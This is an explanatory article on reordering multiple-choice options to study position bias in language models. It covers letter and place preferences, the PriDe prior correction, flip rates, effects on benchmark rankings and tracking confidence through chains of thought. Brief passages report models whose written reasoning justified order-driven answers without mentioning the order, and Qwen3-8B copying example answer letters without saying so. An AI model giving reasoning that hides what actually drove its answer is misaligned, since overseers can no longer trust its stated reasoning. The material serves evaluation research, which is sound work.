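# Reordering answer options to measure how language models reason: position bias, belief trajectories and confidence intervals

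## Multiple-choice questions, written reasoning and the order of options

Researchers reorder answer options to find out what a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on. They ask the model the same question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and compare its choices. A model that relies only on what the options mean should pick the same one every time, but many models do not. The method began as a check on test scores. Models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also use the method to study that reasoning and test whether a model reached its answer by reasoning or through a preference for a letter.

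### From next tokens to an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature governs the pick: at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values let less probable ones through. The probability of a whole passage y₁, y₂, …, y_T after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

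P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) applies the same product to whole steps of reasoning, so a line of argument has a probability under the model, as a single word does. The prompt x appears in every factor, so if it lists options, their order can affect every token that follows, including those in the reasoning.

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave a language model a question with four options, labelled A to D, and ended the prompt with "Answer:". They took the model's choice to be whichever of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" had the highest probability. In one example, the task is to count the numbers in the list 25, 26, …, 100, and the options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The correct answer is 76 because both ends of the list count, while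 subtracting 25 from 100 gives the incorrect answer 75.

Suppose a model's probabilities for the next token are 0.20 for A, 0.48 for B, 0.04 for C and 0.08 for D. The remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence. Researchers usually divide each letter's probability by the total for the four letters, here 0.80, which gives 0.25, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10. The model's answer is B, with a confidence of 0.60.

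Here "76" is the option content and "B" is the option letter, the label for that content in this ordering. The probabilities are for letters, but researchers nearly always want to know about the content.

The other way to get an answer is to let the model write one and search the text for the letter. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, requires a line with "Answer:" followed by a letter and gives no points for anything else. Under that rule, one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% on a four-option test where guessing would earn 25%. The two methods can also give different answers for the same model and question. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which, when the methods differed, the written answer was more robust to reordering than the first-token probabilities. So some apparent sensitivity to order may come from how the researcher reads the answer. Studies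 that follow a model's confidence through its reasoning use letter probabilities because they give a degree of confidence from a single run.

### Benchmarks and chains of thought

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, on which researchers score many models. Three multiple-choice benchmarks come up repeatedly in this field:

- MMLU, the test that Hendrycks and colleagues built, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
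- MMLU-Pro, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, made as a harder successor, has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, most of them with ten options.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, experts with doctoral-level training in the field reach 65%.

GPQA is now largely saturated. The evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running new models on its 198-question "diamond" subset, where the top score was 95.45% in September 2026 (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

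In the procedure described so far, the model answers immediately. It can also write out its reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt is often enough to produce one. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares direct answering with step-by-step answering. Writing out the reasoning can greatly improve accuracy. In the LessWrong post *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought 1*, a small model with four billion parameters went from 42% to 88% accuracy on simple arithmetic questions when it wrote out its steps.

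How much chain-of-thought reasoning helps depends on the questions and the model. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that it raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19% but lowered scores on the original MMLU, which they took to be mostly a test of knowledge. But *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) found that four more recent models all scored higher on MMLU when they reasoned before answering than when they answered directly. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 81.8% to 89.1%.

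Most leading models now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, without being asked, because their developers train them to do so by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Li and colleagues call these thinking models. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI lists about 4,800 tokens per test for GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly 33,000 for DeepSeek V4, while a direct answer takes one token. The model might be deliberating in this text, meaning that the content of the reasoning moves it towards an answer, or it might be writing reasoning to fit an answer it had already chosen.

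### Why reordering is an experiment

An ordering assigns each option content to a place in the list. With K options there are K! orderings, which makes 24 for four options and 3,628,800 for ten. Li and colleagues write the prompt under an ordering π as

x_π = φ(q, s_π(1), s_π(2), …, s_π(K))

where q is the question, s₁ to s_K are the contents and φ is the template that turns them into text. Ideally, they argue, a model's total score over a dataset should be about the same under any two orderings. This is a fairly weak demand. A model could get ten questions wrong under one ordering and ten different questions wrong under another, and its total would not move. A stricter demand is that the model choose the same content for each question under every ordering.

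Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, kept the letters A, B, C and D in their usual order, moved the contents among them and held all other test conditions fixed. They compare the procedure to retesting a person. Someone who knows the material should do equally well on both versions, because the question, the contents of the options and the correct answer are the same. Since only the order changes, a systematic difference in the model's answers must come from the order. Researchers call the tendency behind such a difference position bias, meaning that the model chooses an option for its letter or place rather than its content.

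Accuracy on a benchmark can differ between questions whose correct answer is at A and questions whose correct answer is at D even without position bias, so comparing the two, though simpler than reordering the options, is not a reliable test for it. In one of Hanna and Feng's methods, the model sees the question with a single option and scores that option from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring option is taken as its answer. The model never sees a list, so position bias is impossible. Yet GPT-4.1 mini got only 77.4% of the MMLU questions whose correct answer was at D in the original, against 83.5% to 86.6% for the other three letters.

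Of the 1,140 questions in the sample, 78 had an option such as "all of the above" or "none of the above". That option was correct in 41 of them, and in 37 of those it was at D. A model cannot sensibly judge "all of the above" without seeing the options above it, which explains the low accuracy at D. Excluding the 41 questions raised accuracy at D to 82.6% and nearly closed the gap. Rotating the options of every question avoids the problem, because each question then counts once towards every position, so the positions are compared on the same questions.

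Even when the options are reordered properly, a changed answer may not be a systematic effect of their order. Hanna and Feng ran everything at temperature 0, but they concede that some of the changed answers they counted may be noise, because models served over the internet can give different outputs to identical requests. When a model writes a chain of thought at a higher temperature, the chain also differs from run to run. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence of an order effect, and researchers need to run the same ordering repeatedly to learn how much the answers vary without any reordering.

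Moving an answer from B to C changes its letter, its place in the list and its neighbours at the same time. A model may prefer certain letters, certain places or both, and the neighbours can matter too. In an example from *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model that takes images as well as text switched from the correct "Mickey Mouse" to "Bugs Bunny" when "Mickey Mouse" stayed in place and only other options moved. It made the same switch with the letters removed. Reordering shows that the order caused the change, but finding out which part of the order did so takes further experiments.

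### When the order carries information

The argument holds only if the order gives no information about the answer. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) includes this condition by defining position bias as a change in the prediction when a new arrangement leaves the meaning the same. For some questions, a new arrangement changes the meaning.

Shuffling most clearly causes problems when options refer to other options. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list. "Both a) and b)" is worse because it still makes sense after a shuffle but refers to different answers, so a true option can become false. *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a benchmark of Portuguese law, found 18 such questions when shuffling its options. It left the whole question unshuffled if an option named another option's letter. If the last option was something like "all of the above" or "none of the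 above", it kept that option last and shuffled the rest.

Shuffling numbered or ranked options causes a milder problem. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes an MMLU question about an electronic circuit whose options run through the settings 00, 01, 10 and 11 of two inputs. Shuffling them doesn't change which answer is correct, but it removes a pattern that makes the list easier to read. Gupta and colleagues note that guides to writing tests for people recommend a logical order for this reason, since a random one may burden weaker students. The models they tested lost the most accuracy from shuffling in problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, and the researchers suspected that the missing order was partly to blame. If so, those losses reflect both position bias and the removal of a legitimate aid. Shuffling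 a rating scale from "very negative" to "very positive" causes the same problem, but a researcher can partly avoid this by reversing the scale instead, which keeps the options in a logical order.

The order of options can also give away answers across a whole benchmark, even when no single question looks suspicious. When GPT-4o wrote questions for LegalBench.PT, it strongly tended to make the second option correct. A model that picked B whenever it was unsure would have scored well on the unshuffled version without knowing any law. LegalBench.PT randomised the order to remove this advantage.

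### One question, two orderings

The question about the list from 25 to 100 meets the condition well enough because its options refer to nothing outside themselves and are not originally in numerical order. In the second ordering below, each option's content moves down one place, and the last moves to the top. The probabilities are again invented.

| Letter | Ordering 1 | Probability | Ordering 2 | Probability |
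|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 0.25 | 23 | 0.10 |
| B | 76 | 0.60 | 75 | 0.45 |
| C | 22 | 0.05 | 76 | 0.40 |
| D | 23 | 0.10 | 22 | 0.05 |

This model looks steady when tracked by letter, because it answers B both times, with an average probability of 0.525. To track it by content, the researcher checks which letter each answer's content had in each ordering and assigns that letter's probability to the content.

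| Content | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 (at A) | 0.45 (at B) | 0.35 |
| 76 | 0.60 (at B) | 0.40 (at C) | 0.50 |
| 22 | 0.05 (at C) | 0.05 (at D) | 0.05 |
| 23 | 0.10 (at D) | 0.10 (at A) | 0.10 |

The model has now changed its answer from 76 to 75. It seems to favour 76 for its content but also to have a bias toward B, and in the second ordering the two options were close enough for that bias to change the answer. Averaging by content across both orderings still puts 76 first. Zheng and colleagues use this kind of average to cancel out biases toward letters and positions, but two orderings are too few for that, because 76 has appeared only at B and C, and 75 only at A and B. In a balanced set of orderings, such as the four rotations of this list, each option appears in every position equally often.

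### What a rise in confidence is about

Keeping track of which letter stands for which option becomes more important once the model reasons before answering. Researchers can cut off a chain of thought at successively later points and make the model answer immediately each time to see how its confidence develops. *STEP* (2026) does this by adding "Final Answer:" to the unfinished chain and comparing the probabilities of the candidate answers. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) defines the model's confidence after each step as the probability of its eventual answer token among the options, which is a letter when the options are lettered.

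If the probability of B climbs from 0.30 to 0.90 over the chain in the first ordering, the model may have worked out that the list contains 76 numbers, or its preference for the letter B may have grown. The LessWrong post reports letter preferences in answers forced partway through a chain as well as in direct answers, and the favoured letter sometimes depended on which sentence the chain had reached. A flat curve is no easier to interpret. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that the answer never changed from the start of the chain to the end in about half of its multiple-choice examples. If the answer is B throughout, the model may have settled on 76 early or may prefer the letter B.

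A researcher cannot tell from a model's written reasoning alone whether the order of the options affected its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which reordering the options changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever answer they had reached. So when a model's confidence in an answer rises as it reasons, the cause could be the option's position rather than its content.

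## Why reordering the options changes the answer

A model can assign substantial probability to the right answer and still choose whichever option is at A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested Phi-3-mini, a small open model, with a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, rotated so that each appeared at each letter once. The model answered A all four times, which was correct only in the original order, where heat was at A. In the other three orderings, the options at A were electrical, solar and light, which received probabilities of 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Heat received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, leaving almost nothing for the other two options.

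So the model had learned something about radiators. Light got a large share only when it was at A, while heat got about a third or more at any letter other than A. The wrong answers came from a preference for A that was slightly stronger than the model's belief in heat.

That preference could be for the letter "A" (a letter preference) or for the top of the list (a place preference). Whether it changes the answer also depends on how far ahead the leading content is. A simple formula puts these influences together. When content j stands at place i, give it the weight

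w = c_j × l_i × p_i

where c_j is the model's belief in the content, l_i its preference for the letter shown at that place and p_i its preference for the place itself. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the probabilities. Suppose that l × p is twice as large at A as anywhere else. A content at A then overtakes the leading content if the model believes in it more than half as strongly. If the leader is three times ahead, the order makes no difference. Real models need not combine the influences this neatly, but the formula shows why a preference for A changes some answers and leaves others alone.

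### Telling letters from places

The obvious test for position bias is to move the correct answer from letter to letter and compare the scores. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, using 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. They ran the questions four times, placing the correct answer at A, B, C and then D by swapping it with the option already there. Some models scored lower when the correct answer was at D.

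Those models may avoid the letter "D", or they may avoid the last option in a list. The score falls the same way in both cases because D is always last. The researchers acknowledge that their test "cannot separate token-level and positional bias". Rotating all the options doesn't separate them either. As long as the letters stay in alphabetical order, l_i and p_i always occur together, and the answers depend only on their product. To separate the two, a researcher has to move or remove the letters.

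In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of 20 language models varied with the letter of the correct answer. For each letter, they computed a model's accuracy on the questions where that letter was correct. They then took the standard deviation of these accuracies, in percentage points. A model whose answers don't depend on the options' letters or positions should score near zero.

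In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Over many questions each letter appears at every place, so a preference for a place no longer favours any letter. In the other experiment, they removed the letters and had the model choose among the option texts. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a spread of 5.5 points with the usual letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. On a second benchmark, ARC-Challenge, the spreads were 3.3, 3.7 and 0.6. They concluded that letter preference was the main cause of position bias.

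Changing the labels did not solve the problem. The spread on MMLU was 3.8 with the digits 1 to 4, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with capital letters in brackets. Telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias gave a spread of 6.1, slightly worse than without that instruction.

Place preference varied irregularly between models. Removing the letters reduced the spread of llama-13B on MMLU from 17.4 to 2.6, but that of llama-30B only from 8.5 to 7.0, and it increased that of llama-2-13B from 7.5 to 9.6. The researchers suggest that letter and place preferences had partly cancelled each other out in llama-2-13B, as would happen if a preference for the letter "A" offset a preference against the top of the list.

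The source of these preferences is less clear. Lelièvre and colleagues mention that "A" is a more common token in English than "D". But models that Zheng and colleagues describe as trained on the same data, such as the four sizes of Llama, did not share a favourite letter. Zheng's team guesses that the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings all play a part.

Removing the letters also changes how the researcher reads the answer, which may explain some of the drop in the spread. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues had to compare the probabilities of whole option texts, adjusted for length, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write its option out. The experiment with shuffled letters does not have this problem, although the odd prompts lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU by about three points. For that model, at least, the evidence for a letter preference is good.

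First-letter probabilities can mislead too, because the model may go on to write a different answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, told four small open models to reply with a single letter. The most probable first letter still differed from the written answer on 10% of MMLU questions for Mistral-7B and on 57% for Gemma-7B. For every model except Mistral-7B, the written answers were also less biased towards particular letters. One likely reason is that some replies began with words such as "Sure! The answer is" instead of a letter.

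### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the preference, called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two parts, a prior for the letter and a belief in the content next to it:

P_observed(letter i) = P_prior(letter i) × P_content(content at i) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observed probability is known for each ordering, and the task is to find the prior.

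Taking logarithms turns the product of prior and belief into a sum. The researcher then averages each letter's log probability over the K rotations of the options. Each content appears at every letter exactly once, so the beliefs in the contents add the same amount to every letter's average, and the averages differ only because of the priors. In practice, the researcher estimates the priors by taking the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities and scaling the means to add up to 1.

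In an invented example, a model is asked how many numbers there are from 25 to 100 and must choose between 76 and 75. Its belief is 0.55 in 76 and 0.45 in 75, and its prior is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

| Letter | 76 at A, 75 at B | 75 at A, 76 at B | Geometric mean | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.647 | 0.551 | 0.597 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.353 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.40 |

The model answers A in both orderings, which is 76 in the first and 75 in the second. The last column recovers the prior without using the correct answer. Dividing the probabilities in the first ordering by the prior gives 0.647/0.60 = 1.08 for 76 and 0.353/0.40 = 0.88 for 75. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 0.55 and 0.45. The second ordering gives the same result, so the corrected answer is 76 in both.

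To save computation, Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior on a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and applied the average to the rest. With four options and a 5% sample, this takes an average of 1.15 runs per question instead of 4. The estimates hardly changed when the sample ranged from 2% to 20% of the questions.

The method assumes that a model's belief in each option's content stays the same in every ordering, and the shortcut assumes that one prior fits all questions. If both assumptions held exactly and the estimate were exact, dividing out the prior would make the model's answers agree across orderings. Ok and colleagues found that many answers still changed, and they could not tell which condition had failed. PriDe also does not try to separate the preference for letters from the preference for places. Its prior is the product l × p, which Zheng and colleagues state contains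 both.

### Close options

When PriDe changed a model's answer, the model usually had little confidence in the original answer, and the new one was typically among its top two. The formula for the weights predicts this, since a modest preference can change the answer only when the top options are nearly tied.

Ok and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They asked whether the gap between the two most probable letters in the original order predicted which questions' answers would change under rotation. The gap predicted this well. In a typical case, if one picks a question whose answer changes and another whose answer does not, the first has the smaller gap about 85% of the time.

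There are two reasons to doubt that number. First, the test is partly circular, because the gap comes from one of the answers used to decide whether a question counts as changing. Leaving that answer out lowered the figure to 82%. Second, the gap might only identify questions the model gets wrong. But among questions that a model got wrong in every ordering, the gap still distinguished, 76% of the time, those whose wrong answer changed from those whose wrong answer stayed the same.

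However, a small gap does not always mean that the model finds two contents equally plausible. In the radiator example, the gap was small in two of the orderings because the model's belief in heat and its preference for A were about equally strong. The gap in any single ordering reflects both the belief and the preference. Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty inside the model causes the changes.

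Close options also make answers change when nobody has reordered anything. Ok and colleagues put 535 MMLU questions to three closed models from OpenAI and compared two calls with the same ordering to two calls with different orderings:

| Model | Answers that differ, same ordering | Answers that differ, new ordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

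Only for GPT-6 Luna did reordering clearly add to the noise between identical calls.

### Preferences that come from the prompt

A model's preference for a letter can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Benchmark prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question. Zheng and colleagues noticed that llama-30B tended to avoid C when the prompt had no examples and to favour it when there were five.

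Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built a test called NonsenseQA to study this. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of five to twenty random words, with four options of one to six random words each. The researchers picked the "correct" option at random. Nobody can know the answers, so a model should score about 25%.

The researchers tested 13 open models with five solved examples in the prompt and moved the correct answer to each letter in turn. A model that always answers A would get every question right when the correct answers are at A and none otherwise, for an average of 25%. A fixed preference for a letter or place therefore cannot raise the average. But the researchers also moved the correct answers in the examples to the same letter as the test question's, so a model could succeed by copying that letter.

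GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B did this almost perfectly, averaging 95.4% and 95.2%. Gemma-3-27B and Ministral-3-8B did it far less often, averaging 44.4% and 40.3%. GPT-OSS-20B referred openly to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B did not mention them in its reasoning, but its 67% average shows that they clearly affected its answers.

The paper is inconsistent about the original order, in which the correct answers are spread across the letters. It reports about 25% for every model in the text but 96.3% for GPT-OSS-20B in the table. Only the lower number fits the explanation that models copy a shared letter, because the original order has no shared letter to copy.

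Results on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday questions with five options, suggest that a model copies the pattern even when it has a real question to work on, not only when the question means nothing and copying may be sensible. Nemotron-3-Nano scored 64% in the original order but about 89% on average when the examples and the test questions had their correct answers at the same letter.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes, had the models write out the whole option instead of a letter, or did both. Writing out the option reduced the copying more than removing the letters did. With both changes, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%, though GPT-OSS-20B still reached 54%. A model can still copy the answer's position when there is no letter to copy. Reordering experiments should therefore keep the examples the same while moving the test question's options,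 or leave examples out of the prompt.

### How often answers change and where they land

Researchers often summarise position bias by counting how often a model chooses each letter across a benchmark. Ok and colleagues showed that the unevenness of these counts combines how often the order changes the model's answer with how strongly the answers that change lean towards certain letters.

Suppose a researcher asks every question under all K rotations of its options. If the model chooses the same content every time, it answers with each letter exactly once, because each rotation puts that content at a different letter. Only questions where the chosen content changes can therefore make the letter counts uneven. The flip rate, F, is the share of questions where this happens. A model that always answers A flips on every question, because the content at A changes with each rotation.

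Let g_r be the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r, and f_r the share of all answers that do. The stable questions make up 1 − F of the total and put 1/K of their answers on each letter, so

f_r = (1 − F)/K + F × g_r

Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves

f_r − 1/K = F × (g_r − 1/K)

Every letter's distance from an even share is thus F times its distance among the flipping questions. The same must be true of the standard deviation across the letters:

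spread of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

where the positional skew is the standard deviation of the g_r.

Consider two hypothetical models on a benchmark with four options per question. Model 1 flips on 20% of the questions and always answers A on those. Model 2 flips on 60%. On those, it answers A half the time and splits the rest evenly among B, C and D.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
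| Flip rate | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share of A where the model flips | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Positional skew | 0.433 | 0.144 |
| Share of A in all answers | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Spread of all answers | 0.0866 | 0.0866 |

For Model 1 the skew is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4) = 0.433, so the product is 0.20 × 0.433 = 0.0866. For Model 2 the product is 0.60 × 0.144, which is the same apart from rounding. The two models have identical letter counts, but the order matters for three times as many questions in Model 2. Ok and colleagues found a similar pair in real results, where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had nearly the same spread from opposite combinations of the two factors.

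The identity holds for any balanced set of orderings, including all K! of them, but not for unbalanced sets. If a researcher uses only two orderings, and the correct content is in position B and then in position C, a model that answers correctly both times seems to favour B and C. With four orderings drawn at random, the spread typically differed from the product by about a sixth, though a correction that needs no answer key can fix this.

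Rotations miss some flips. Rotating a list of four options keeps neighboring options next to each other, except when one wraps around the end, so any two options appear in only four of the twelve possible pairs of positions. For the models that Ok and colleagues ran under all 24 orderings, the average flip rate was 38% with rotations and 47% with every ordering, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

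### What the two factors track

Ok and colleagues computed the flip rate and the skew for 41 versions of open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed ranking. The skew's correlation with accuracy was only −0.33. Li and colleagues found that position bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and in languages other than English, which would also fit a link between bias and accuracy.

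Some of the link between flip rate and accuracy is automatic, because every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, which limits how often an accurate model can flip. With four options and an accuracy of 90%, at most 40% of the questions can flip. This limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or lower, where the correlation was still −0.88. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer in every ordering never flips, so a low flip rate doesn't prove that a model knows the answers.

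The skew resembles the model's prior over the letters. The researchers estimated that prior with PriDe on 5% of the questions and compared it with the skew in the answers to the remaining questions that flipped. The typical cosine similarity was 0.87 on four-option benchmarks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. It dropped to −0.10 when the researchers scrambled the letters of the prior. Dividing out the real prior reduced the skew and hardly affected the flip rate, while dividing out a scrambled prior increased the skew.

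That last result comes closest to a causal test, but the researchers changed only the output probabilities, not the process inside the model that produces them. They also stress that the identity is arithmetic. It correctly splits the spread into two parts for any set of answers, whatever produced them, so it cannot explain why a model flips or leans towards A. Because the letters stayed in alphabetical order throughout, the lean they measured may be towards the letter "A", the first place in the list, or both.

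## What option order does to benchmark scores

Most benchmarks list each question's options in one fixed order, so a model's score depends partly on how often the correct answer is in a position the model favors. Suppose the correct answer is at B in 40% of a benchmark's questions and at each of the other three letters in 20%. Model X solves 60% of the questions and picks B on the rest. Model Y solves 64% and guesses evenly among the four letters on the rest.

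| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it knows | 60% | 64% |
| Lucky answers, original order | 16% | 9% |
| Score, original order | 76% | 73% |
| Lucky answers, average over rotations | 10% | 9% |
| Score, average over rotations | 70% | 73% |

With the options in their original order, the weaker model scores higher because the letter it picks most often matches the answer key. Averaging each model's scores over rotations of the options corrects the ranking, but both scores still include answers that were correct by chance.

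A model's preference for one answer position can change its score substantially. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) tested 11 open models on MMLU with every correct answer at the same letter. Llama2-7b scored 41.8% in the original order, 66.4% with the correct answers at A and 23.4% with them at D. Llama2-7b-chat, a version trained further for conversation, did best with them at B. It scored 36 points below Llama2-7b when the correct answers were at A and 39 points above it when they were at B. No real answer key is this lopsided, so these results are extremes, not estimates of the error in a published score.

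### The 2024 studies

Gupta and colleagues ran ten open models on MMLU with the answer options in their original order and in two random shuffles. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original and the shuffled version, and averaged the result over the two shuffles. Every model scored lower on this measure than on ordinary accuracy.

Some drop was almost inevitable. A question that a model gets right in both versions is also one it gets right in the original, so the stricter score can never be higher. The size of the drop is more informative, and a simple calculation gives something to compare it with. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest afresh in each version, its ordinary accuracy is

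a = k + (1 − k)/4

and the share it gets right in both versions is

k + (1 − k)/16 = 1.25a − 0.25

The last column below applies this formula to five of the models.

| Model | Original order | Right in both | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 46.5% | 49.1% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |
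| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |

Guessing alone would produce the whole drop for the two Llama models and most of it for the others. Real models can also partly know an answer, so the rest of the drop could come from questions where a model gives two options similar probabilities. It could also come from the loss of a logical order, which Gupta and colleagues found in more than 95% of MMLU.

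The same calculation weakens their finding about problem-solving subjects. Gemma-7B-Instruct fell from 38.9% to 22.2% on those subjects, losing 43% of its score. The formula predicts a fall to 23.6%, so most of the loss follows from the low starting score.

Alzahrani and colleagues tested how reordering options affects a leaderboard. They shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, after checking by hand that no option referred to another, and compared ordinary accuracy before and after. They didn't require a model to answer correctly in both orders, so scores could rise as well as fall, and four of the 11 models improved. Five models changed rank. Yi-6b lost 8.3 points and fell from third to ninth, while Llama2-13b-chat gained 6 points and rose from ninth to fifth. The subset was small and several models had similar scores, so modest changes were enough to alter their ranks.

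The study is better known for reporting that small changes can move a model by up to eight places in the ranking. That figure covers a wider set of changes, including labelling the options with rare symbols instead of letters, putting every correct answer at B and scoring the model by showing it one option at a time. Other small changes, such as removing the subject's name from the instructions or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:", left the ranking almost the same.

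Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) found in *SCORE* that option order also affected the scores of larger models that wrote out their answers. They ran MMLU-Pro ten times, moving all the correct answers to a different letter each time, and accuracy varied by 4 to 13.5 points depending on the model. Llama-3.1 405B could appear almost level with Llama-3.1 70B, at 70.5% against 69.5%, or far ahead, at 75% against 63%.

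### Measuring how answers fluctuate

A total score can hide changes in individual answers, so researchers have proposed several measures that track each question across orderings. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (Goliakova, Renard and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for most of them. The table applies the main ones to three invented sets of answers to the question about the list from 25 to 100, where the correct answer is 76.

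| Answers under four orderings | Average accuracy | Right every time | Right at least once | Flips | Pairs of orderings that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76, 76, 75, 76 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 75, 75, 75, 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75, 22, 75, 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |

Each measure for a benchmark is the average over its questions. Goliakova and colleagues call the share of questions that a model gets right every time its worst accuracy. The sensitivity gap is the share it gets right at least once minus its worst accuracy. In the last row, the gap is 0 because the model only moves between wrong options, but the flip rate reflects its three changes of answer.

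*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) introduced the sensitivity gap, the difference between a model's scores under the most and least helpful option orderings. GPT-4 had a gap of 13.1 points even where its accuracy exceeded 90%, according to *Order Matters*, a summary from the researchers' company, Megagon. The researchers used the answer key to choose these orderings, so a random shuffle would change the score much less.

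Running every ordering takes a lot of compute, so Goliakova and colleagues tested whether a few orderings could predict the flip rate over all of them. They used ten models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The rotations explained 95% of the variation in the full flip rate, and the same number of random orderings explained 94%. The original order and its reverse explained 83%, while two random orderings explained only 48%.

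### Correcting and combining answers

The remedy that needs the fewest model calls is to divide out the model's prior over the option letters, as PriDe does. When PriDe estimates that prior from a 5% sample of the questions, it averages 1.15 calls per question with four options and 1.45 with ten.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, compared answers under an ordering and its reverse, and also used the two orderings to counter the bias. The researcher asks the question in both orders, multiplies the two probabilities that each option's text received, and picks the option with the largest product. This takes two calls per question and doesn't require an estimate of the prior.

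Multiplying an answer's scores from the original and reversed lists cancels some preferences but not others. Suppose a model favours A, B, C and D in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. An answer at A moves to D when the list is reversed, so the preference multiplies its combined score by 8 × 1 = 8. An answer at B moves to C and gets 4 × 2 = 8. Every answer gets the same factor, so the preference cancels. But if the ratio is 2 : 1 : 1 : 1, answers at the ends of the list get a factor of 2 and those in the middle get 1, so the answers at the ends keep an advantage.

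Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to models' scores on MMLU. A preference that changed steadily from A to D altered none of the product's answers, while a preference for the outer letters, A and D, kept almost all of its effect. Dividing out the prior largely removed both. In the models' own preferences on four-option benchmarks, about half of the unevenness was of the kind that reversing the options doesn't cancel.

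Pezeshkpour and Hruschka instead took a majority vote over ten random orderings, which takes ten calls. Voting, and a separate method in which the model explained its reasoning first, improved accuracy by up to 8 points. A vote needs only the final answers, so it also works for models whose probabilities aren't available, but it ignores how close each decision was. In the radiator example, a vote over the four rotations would end in a four-way tie, while adding the probabilities would give heat.

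A vote also produces a single answer per question, so its flip rate is zero by construction and isn't evidence that the model itself is stable.

The strictest scoring method counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right under every ordering. This removes many lucky answers, but with four options it takes 4 calls per question to test the rotations and 24 to test all orderings. With ten options, testing every ordering is impractical. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) points out that a sample of orderings gives only an upper bound on the strict score, since an untested ordering could produce a wrong answer.

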